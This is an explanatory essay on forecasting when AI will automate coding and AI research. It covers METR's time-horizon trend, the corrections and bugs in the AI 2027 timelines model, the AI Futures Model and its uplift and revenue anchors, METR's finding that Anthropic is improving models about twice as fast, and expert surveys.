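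Faisal reports that METR rated every system from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". These ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study and especially to quantify.

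For any milestone that includes choosing what to research, a forecaster can apply the 3.6-month doubling time to the part of the job that a program can grade, but has to estimate the rate for the rest by judgement. If the rest improves more slowly, it will determine when the milestone is reached, however fast the measured horizon grows.

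## The AI 2027 timelines model: how corrections moved the date

In April 2025, a month after METR published its first doubling time, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. By the project's count, almost a million people visited the website within weeks. A timelines model based on METR's trend supported the choice of 2027. Over the following months, critics and the forecasters corrected the model. These corrections moved one of its median dates by more than two years, and hardly any of that change came from new data about AI.

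### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, which only has to replace the engineers.

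Time-horizon extension, the simpler of their two methods, extrapolates METR's trend until the horizon is long enough. The table gives the medians they chose, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
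| Chance of exponential, superexponential and slower growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

The required horizons are measured in working time. Only the 15-minute figure came directly from METR. The doubling time was a compromise between 7 months (the trend since 2019), 3.5 months (since 2024) and 2.5 months (on another coding benchmark). Lifland's required horizon of 10 years is about 80 times Jurkovic's. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure because METR's tasks leave out many difficulties of a real job and its contractors work more slowly than a company's own engineers.

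The other method, benchmarks and gaps, first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks. It then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and the job. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for handling longer projects, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 6.9 for speed and cost, 5.5 for anything he had overlooked, and about 6 for three smaller gaps. The forecasting company FutureSearch used the same framework but allowed 18 months for feedback and almost 15 for anything overlooked. Its median forecast was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic, so the choice of inputs alone moved the median by up to five years.

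FutureSearch warned in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model. Allowing for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, changed the three medians to 2033, 2030 and 2028.

### What more runs can fix

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the inputs. In each run, the program draws one value from every distribution and calculates a date. One run might combine a 3-month doubling time with a required horizon of one year and exponential growth. The forecast's cumulative curve shows the share of thousands of runs that have reached the milestone by each date. The program correlates the sizes of the gaps, so a run with one large gap tends to have other large gaps. If it drew them independently, large and small gaps would often cancel out and the forecast would be too narrow.

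Because the draws are random, repeating the simulation gives slightly different results. If a share $p$ of $n$ runs reach the milestone by some date, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 5,000 runs, a share of 30% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If about 12% of the runs fall in each year around the median, the standard error of the median is about 0.7 months. Using 100 times as many runs would make both errors ten times smaller.

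If an equation contains a mistake, every run repeats it, so more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong date. More runs also can't correct a badly chosen distribution or account for an uncertain input that the modeller has fixed at one value. The April model fixed two such inputs, the starting horizon (at 15 minutes) and the rate at which superexponential growth speeds up.

### A curve that reaches infinity

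In the model's superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 5 months, the next two take 4.5 and 4.05, and the first $n$ together take

$$5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{n-1})=50\,(1-0.9^n)$$

months. However large $n$ gets, the total stays below 50. The first 15 doublings take about 40 months, and the infinitely many after them fit into the last 10.

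The most detailed critique of the model came in June 2025 from the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, who worked out the general equation. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the horizon after time $t$ is

$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. This becomes infinite at $t=T_0/\alpha$, whatever $H_0$ is. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of 10 working years when the first doubling takes 5 months.

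| Each doubling takes | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| The same time | 81 months | 260 months |
| 5% less time | 57 months | 93 months |
| 10% less time | 41 months | 50 months |
| 15% less time | 31 months | 33 months |

With the 10% setting, an AI that starts 60 billion times further behind arrives only nine months later. titotal reports that when a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026 and the median was 2035. The change delayed the exponential runs by many years but hardly affected the superexponential ones.

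The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then start with a doubling time of about 18 years. This is a sensible use of the curve and largely answers the nanosecond example, but it doesn't justify the 10%, which matters far more than any plausible error in the starting horizon. Lowering it to 5% delays the date by 16 months, and raising it to 15% brings the date forward by 10 months. Lifland later admitted in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he had set this number crudely.

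### Why growth might speed up

The forecasters originally gave little support for superexponential growth, and one of their arguments counted against it. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them. This brings release dates closer together, so true progress was slower than it appeared on METR's chart. They withdrew the argument after titotal pointed this out. Their fuller reply, in late 2025, relied on two other arguments.

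One argument for superexponential growth supposes that an AI will eventually be better than the best human coders at tasks of every length. Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans, so there may be no length at which this AI's success rate drops below 80%, in which case its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The forecasters expected this to happen gradually instead of at the last moment. METR's Thomas Kwa considers this a good argument for eventual superexponential growth but says there are few data on how strong it will be.

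*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* challenges the premise that the horizon becomes infinite. An AI that sometimes makes mistakes it can't recover from will eventually make one if the task is long enough. If the chance of such a mistake is $\varepsilon$ per hour of human work, the chance of completing a task of $t$ hours is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the 80% horizon is about $0.22/\varepsilon$ hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but only an AI that never makes such mistakes has an infinite one. The forecasters had considered a finite horizon possible but less likely, because a very fast AI could make many attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success, though the AI must be able to tell which attempt worked.

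Another difficulty is that METR bases its task times only on people who succeed. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that could do half of all such "seven-year tasks" might already be better at them than people, even though its time horizon would still be finite.

Even if the argument is right, its premise is that the superhuman AI arrives, and little about the date follows from it. An acceleration that began only at horizons of a century would not have affected Lifland's date, because he required a horizon of only 10 years.

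The other argument is that later doublings should be easier because of the skills they require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with every long task. In their critique, titotal objects that today's AI learns from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The curve also implies growth that is hard to believe. At the model's median settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which leaves almost no time to train a new system.

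I find a delayed acceleration

 more plausible than one that starts at 15 minutes, and Lifland's own intuitions pointed the same way. He expected growth to speed up substantially once tasks took weeks or months, and by his estimates the model's curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones. In a May 2025 revision, he gave superexponential growth only a 25% chance of applying from the start, but about a 90% chance of beginning eventually.

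Past data can't determine which curve is right. In the critique, titotal fitted two accelerating curves closely to METR's 11 data points. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, and *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* later confirmed this with a fuller statistical model.

The next ten months of data also did not distinguish the model's exponential curve from its superexponential one. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, and excluding any speed-up from AI research assistance, the median exponential curve gives 70 minutes in February 2026 and the superexponential curve gives 78. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 70 minutes, with an error far larger than the 8-minute gap between the curves. However, the two curves reach Lifland's 10-year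 requirement three years apart.

The recent acceleration could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a benchmark that gives AI no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

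### Running the model backwards

Backcasting means running a model into the past and comparing the result with what happened. The forecasters had not done this before publishing. When titotal did, the modeled speed of AI progress was about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, relative to a speed of 1 in 2024. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug in how the code increased the speed-up from AI assistance. Let $m_0$ be the speed-up at the start, $m_f$ the speed-up from a superhuman coder, and $x$ the share of the way from one to the other. The code used

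$$m(x)=m_0^{\,1-x}\,m_f^{\,x}$$

but Lifland had meant to apply this formula only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

$$m(x)=1+(m_0-1)^{1-x}(m_f-1)^{x}$$

With his values of 1.1 and 8.5, the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The same distance into the past ($x=-0.5$), it should have been 1.01, but the code gave 0.40. A value below 1 means that AI tools slowed researchers down, which nobody believed. Fixing this bug alone made the median date about nine months later.

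Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve fit METR's past results much better, which the forecasters attributed largely to luck. The exponential curve fitted the three earliest systems worse because its doubling time of 4.5 months was too short for those years. The bug had hidden this by slowing down the modeled past progress, which shows that a backcast can look good because two errors cancel out.

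The forecasters also caution against relying too much on backcasts, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said he was unsure how much weight to give them. His belief that growth will eventually accelerate doesn't come from past data, so he felt that using those data to set the rate of acceleration was a bit like cheating. That is a fair concern about tuning a curve, but backcasts are still worth running because they can expose impossible values.

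### Comparing the text with the code

The model's roughly 300 lines of code were public, and titotal found by reading them that the simulation never used the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. That curve implied that AI would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used each forecaster's own judgement, which was August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. The forecasters defended adjusting a fit by judgement but agreed that their text had been unclear. At first, titotal wrongly accused them of leaving these judgements out of the write-up, which listed them in a table.

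The forecasters and titotal also disagreed about the fitted curve's ceiling. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* originally stated that changing the ceiling made little difference. But the forecasters had tried only values around 2.0, all above the target score of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the target. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI had already nearly peaked. The forecasters rightly rejected this, because known solutions scored about twice as high.

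The forecasters drew the best-known graph from *AI 2027* with a simplified formula rather than the model, and the formula turned out to have its own bug. They apologised and said that comparing new AI systems with the curve had made their forecast look less accurate than it was, because the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model.

A stricter form of code review, rebuilding the model from its written description and comparing the results, would probably have missed the nine-month bug. The description gave only that the rate of progress "goes up exponentially" between its starting and final values, which is true of both the faulty formula and the intended one. Running the model backwards exposed the problem without anyone having to know what Lifland had meant.

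### What each correction was worth

Lifland made seven changes in a May 2025 revision prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up gives each change's effect, in months, on Lifland's median.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
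| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Larger starting share for software | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of workforce growth | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

Applying the corrections one at a time shows that the one with the largest effect fixed a conceptual error. The April model assumed that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, software improves twice as fast. But researchers use up the easiest improvements first, so the same productivity brings less progress later.

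The individual effects add up to 21 months for one method and 13 for the other, while the total shifts were 18 and 15 months. Sampling noise explains part of the difference, since Lifland warns that effects based on 5,000 runs can be off by a month or two. The changes also interact. For example, uncertainty about the 10% matters only in runs with superexponential growth, so its effect depends on how common those runs are. To test for such an interaction, a modeller has to change both inputs together.

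Treating the 10% rate as uncertain moved the median by only a month, even though the forecast date is very sensitive to that rate. Faster and slower rates shift the median in opposite directions, so the uncertainty mostly widens the forecast.

The May revision moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to February 2029. The later bug fix and a few smaller improvements moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

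### Whether a flawed model beats none

According to titotal, a model should have strong theoretical support or a record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it, and the AI 2027 timelines model had neither. It used at least nine parameters to extend a trend of 11 data points, and people were making life decisions because of it. Titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

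The forecasters replied that relying on intuition alone would be worse than using a model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform work, even if they refuse to put a number on it. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the question, since it could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or taking AI companies' short timelines seriously. With a simpler model, the forecasters would have had to adjust for the missing factors by intuition, and including those factors in the model let others see the adjustments.

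The corrections support the forecasters on that last point. Critics could find the errors and measure their effects only because the model was public, and they could not have checked an intuitive forecast this way. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for this work. But readers who relied on the 55% in April 2025 had a number that fell by nearly half when others checked it.

Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was already 2030, later than either of his models gave, because he expected the factors they left out to cause delays. The corrected model gave a date within months of his. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and at the end of the month they replaced the model with one that dropped the RE-Bench step.

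## The AI Futures Model: three methods that agreed, and a surprise three months later

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, simulates AI research from today through to superintelligence, with AI speeding up the research as it improves. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts from this model earlier three times, in April, August and November 2026. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when an automated coder would arrive using three methods and got nearly the same answer from each. In November, METR reported a rate of progress that had a probability below 4% even in his version of the model.

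### A loop of research and automation

In the model, human researchers, AI systems and computers for running experiments produce better algorithms. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute. Higher effective compute makes AI more capable, and AI then does a larger share of the research.

The model tracks two research skills, coding ability and "research taste". Coding ability determines how fast a company can carry out experiments. Research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and interpreting results, determines how much the company learns from each one. The automated coder is the milestone for coding. A superhuman AI researcher also has the taste of the best human researchers, so the company no longer needs people for research. The milestones after that are AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and superintelligence,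 which exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and a typical professional.

In the December version, the forecaster guessed the time horizon an automated coder needs, and the model extended METR's trend to find how much effective compute AI would need to reach it. Slower growth in computing power or staff delays reaching that level of compute, and help from AI speeds it up.

After the superhuman researcher arrives, new ideas get harder to find, but AI gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without more computers. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised it to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

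The AI Futures Project acknowledged that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, which gave later dates than he would have, though he didn't trust it much either.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a much smaller alternative for METR, with 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa had found the larger model hard to understand and far too sensitive to the assumed shape of time-horizon growth, so the small one does without time horizons. It has two equations:

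$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $C$ is computation, $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computation, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ is how fast automation rises after that.

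Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks at the start of 2026 and $1/v$ is 2.85, both the middle of Kwa's ranges. To reach 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of about two million. Kwa put annual growth at 5-fold for algorithmic efficiency and 2.6-fold for computation, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in late 2031. In the full simulation, automation speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find and computation grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

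Slow automation and steeply diminishing returns delay this date the most. Kwa found that it would fall after 2036 only if both occurred together, or if AI progress stalled or governments slowed it down. He took the result as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions hold in a simpler model. That is useful evidence that they don't depend on some obscure setting among the 33. It is weaker evidence about the date, because Kwa drew many of his inputs from other timelines models and matched the AI Futures Model's projection of computing power after 2030. He also couldn't test his model on the past, since AI did little research before 2025.

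The equations also show why speeding up progress is much harder than speeding up researchers. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, doubling the labour makes algorithms improve only 15% faster, because experiments still need computers. For algorithms to improve 1.7 times as fast, a company would need about 14 times the labour.

### The revision in April

Kokotajlo and colleagues first revised their forecasts in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

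By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time (4 months instead of 5.5) accounts for about twice as much of his shift as his lower required horizon (1 year instead of 3). Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. If growth were exponential, reaching the required horizon from there would take 68 months with the old inputs and 43 with the new ones. The shorter doubling time alone would save about 18 months, and the lower requirement alone about 9. The model's median moved less than this, probably because its growth accelerates, so the last doublings were already short.

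The forecasters also pointed to the spread of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, reasoning that it would be a good reason for doubt if nobody inside the companies thought it possible by 2029.

### From 2x to 20x in 21 months

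By August the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because the horizon an automated coder needs is so uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they added two other ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, which they call anchors. One uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the other AI companies' revenue.

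They preferred uplift, and a simple version of the method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every $T$ months, the wait is

$$t=T\log_2\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_0-1}$$

where $u_0$ is today's uplift and $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift from an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

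Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Inputs | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The requirement of 32 is the full model's median, and using it changes the forecast by less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, for which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic once chose requirements that differed by a factor of 80.

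The starting value is the weak point. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo therefore treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, and considers that very unlikely. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between these sources and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research as a whole.

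For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fitted an exponential curve relating the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they assumed growth would slow to five- to sevenfold a year from then on.

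### How independent the anchors were

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. A fourth comparison supported that date. Events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027.

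How much confidence this justifies depends on whether the methods could have gone wrong separately. Suppose each date has an error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two methods have correlation $\rho$. The average of three dates then has an error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

If $s$ is 12 months and the errors are independent, the average would typically be off by 7 months, and two of the dates would typically differ by about 17. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average would typically be off by 11 months, which is hardly better than a single method, but two of the dates would typically differ by only 8. A forecaster should therefore expect methods that share most of their errors to agree closely.

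The three methods shared the larger model and its projections of computing power, and their other inputs also overlapped. The revenue curve depends on the capabilities index, which Kokotajlo also used to correct the survey's growth rate because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Much of the evidence for the two new anchors came from Anthropic's staff and sales.

One person also chose all the inputs to each of the agreeing forecasts. Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 15 months will find it easy to believe horizon, uplift and revenue inputs that give roughly the same date.

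The three forecasters differed from each other much more than Kokotajlo's three methods did. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, they gave these dates for the automated coder:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

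All three forecasters used the same model and anchors, so the 26-month gap between their medians comes from differences in their inputs, the weights they gave the anchors, and their adjustments. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo instead made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's because the anchors agreed.

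### Twice as fast at Anthropic

An unexpectedly early test of the forecasts came from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people carried out the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

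METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One of its main pieces of evidence was the estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Other reasonable analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

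METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration by October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains part of the reasoning: a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, also says that staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and should be discounted at least as much as the earlier survey. If Kokotajlo's discount still applies, the true gain is a third of the reported one, so 12 becomes about 4.7 (1 + 11/3), and the simple uplift method gives a date of about October 2027 for the arrival of an automated coder.

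Anthropic's own analysis had already come close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, though the company thought it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

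Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues converted its findings into their model's terms and got a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is $1+0.8\times0.9$, or about 1.7. They estimated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which in August had seemed to be ahead of actual progress.

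A result at the low end of METR's evidence would have been much less surprising. A pace of 1.4 with the same 80% share gives a speed-up of 1.3, and a pace of 1.3 gives 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers Kokotajlo had deferred to on uplift, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. So the size of the miss depends on how accurate METR's central estimate is.

### Keeping the runs that match

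The forecasters' model had just put the probability of what seemed to have happened at under 4%, and they needed new dates quickly. They kept the model's equations and input distributions but discarded the simulated runs that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

This is a crude form of Bayesian updating. Each run starts from inputs drawn from the prior, so if the observation is exact and the model is right, the inputs of the surviving runs are a sample from the posterior. The method needs no new mathematics, and it shows what the observation implies for every other part of the model. In the median surviving run, for example, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

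It also discards most of the runs. Of 5,000 runs, fewer than 200 would reach 1.7, and if one in ten of those met a second condition, fewer than 20 would remain. With 20 runs, the median could easily be off by two months from chance alone, and the tails would be almost meaningless. Given more computing time, the program can solve this by drawing runs until enough match.

More computing cannot fix the reliance on the tails of the prior. Forecasters think mostly about the middle of an input's range, and few could explain why they gave an extreme value a probability of 2% rather than 0.5%, yet these extreme values survive the filter. Several combinations of inputs can produce a 1.7-fold speed-up, such as those with excellent research taste, nearly complete coding automation, or experiments that need few computers. These combinations imply different futures, and the mix that survives the filter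 depends on how much probability the forecaster happened to give each extreme.

One result suggests that the filter had favoured rather extreme runs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. In a run that meets both conditions, the part due to AI grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. The typical run that had to match only the November figure was growing even faster, and many of those runs were already taking off.

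Filtering the runs on 1.7 also ignores measurement error, because it treats METR's estimate as exact when METR allowed for a wide range. Suppose the model's median for the speed-up had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and METR's estimate could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. If both distributions are normal on a logarithmic scale, weighting them by their precision gives a speed-up of about 1.4, so a forecaster who trusted the model would have moved less than halfway from 1.25 to 1.7. Weighting every run by how well it fits the estimate, instead of keeping or discarding it, would make this adjustment automatically.

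But the forecasters had good reason to trust the model less. If someone had been 90% sure of its structure before November, and the only alternative gave the observation a 40% chance instead of 4%, the alternative would be slightly more likely afterwards, at 53%. The filtered date of February 2027 comes only from the original model, so it doesn't account for what the alternative predicts. It is a poor guide whether METR's estimate was too high or the model's predicted progress was too slow, and it looks too early if the estimate was too high.

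### Six routes to a superhuman researcher

The forecasters did not rely on the filter alone. Their other methods mostly extend recent trends, without modelling further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
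| Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its tasks | late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The dates for uplift per point depend on whether AI was already meaningfully helping Anthropic a year earlier. If it wasn't, all the speed-up happened within the year and the trend is steeper. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements can keep leading to further improvements without more hardware.

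The dates in the table span about 16 months. As in August, the methods are less independent than they look. The taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of the others start from Anthropic's internal record of its own speed-up. If that record overstates AI's role, nearly every date in the table moves later.

The forecasters' own timelines shortened. Kokotajlo had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They now all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's report was the largest influence on the change.

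Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he warned against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He thought much of the change was overdue, since the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. That is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored those statements, although findings from an outside group with access to the data are better evidence than a company's own claims.

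It is still unclear why the model missed. Lifland and colleagues tried changing its inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that the model may underestimate the speed-up from coding by AI systems that are close to the automated-coder milestone, as it would if it assigned most of the benefit to full automation. Part of the miss might also come from the observed data. METR thought that something other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and a one-off jump of that kind would look like a steeper trend for some time afterwards.

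### What outsiders can check

The figure of 1.7 rests on two judgements by METR, the doubled pace and the 80% share. Readers can see some of the evidence for the pace but much less for the share, because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. People who saw the redacted material disagreed about it, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. If AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.45.

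METR's conclusion also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that messier work may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ramez Naam's comparison of forecasts with AI companies' workplace records suggests the same.

Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic decides what access it gets. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, agreed that the debate needs more and better concrete evidence above all.

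## Surveys and expert panels: whether forecasters come to agree

The three AI Futures forecasters disagreed by about two years despite sharing a model. In larger and more varied groups, medians differ by decades. Researchers have used surveys, tournaments and panels to find out whether such gaps close when new evidence appears or when people who disagree talk to each other.

### What AI researchers answered in 2023

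The largest survey appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, the survey team contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI might become smarter than people. That makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means most respondents were estimating the date of an event they hadn't thought about extensively.

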